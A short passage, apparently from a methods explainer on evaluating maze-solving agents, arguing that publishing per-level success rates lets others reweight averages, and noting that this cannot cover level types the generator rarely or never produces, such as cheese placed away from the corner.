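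Stating the distribution also lets other researchers reuse the results. If a tester publishes the success rate on every sampled level, someone who cares mainly about dense mazes can give those levels more weight and recalculate the average without running the agent again. This works poorly for levels that are rare in the sample, and not at all for levels the generator never produces. For example, if the generator always puts the cheese in the corner, reweighting can't show what the agent does when the cheese is somewhere else.
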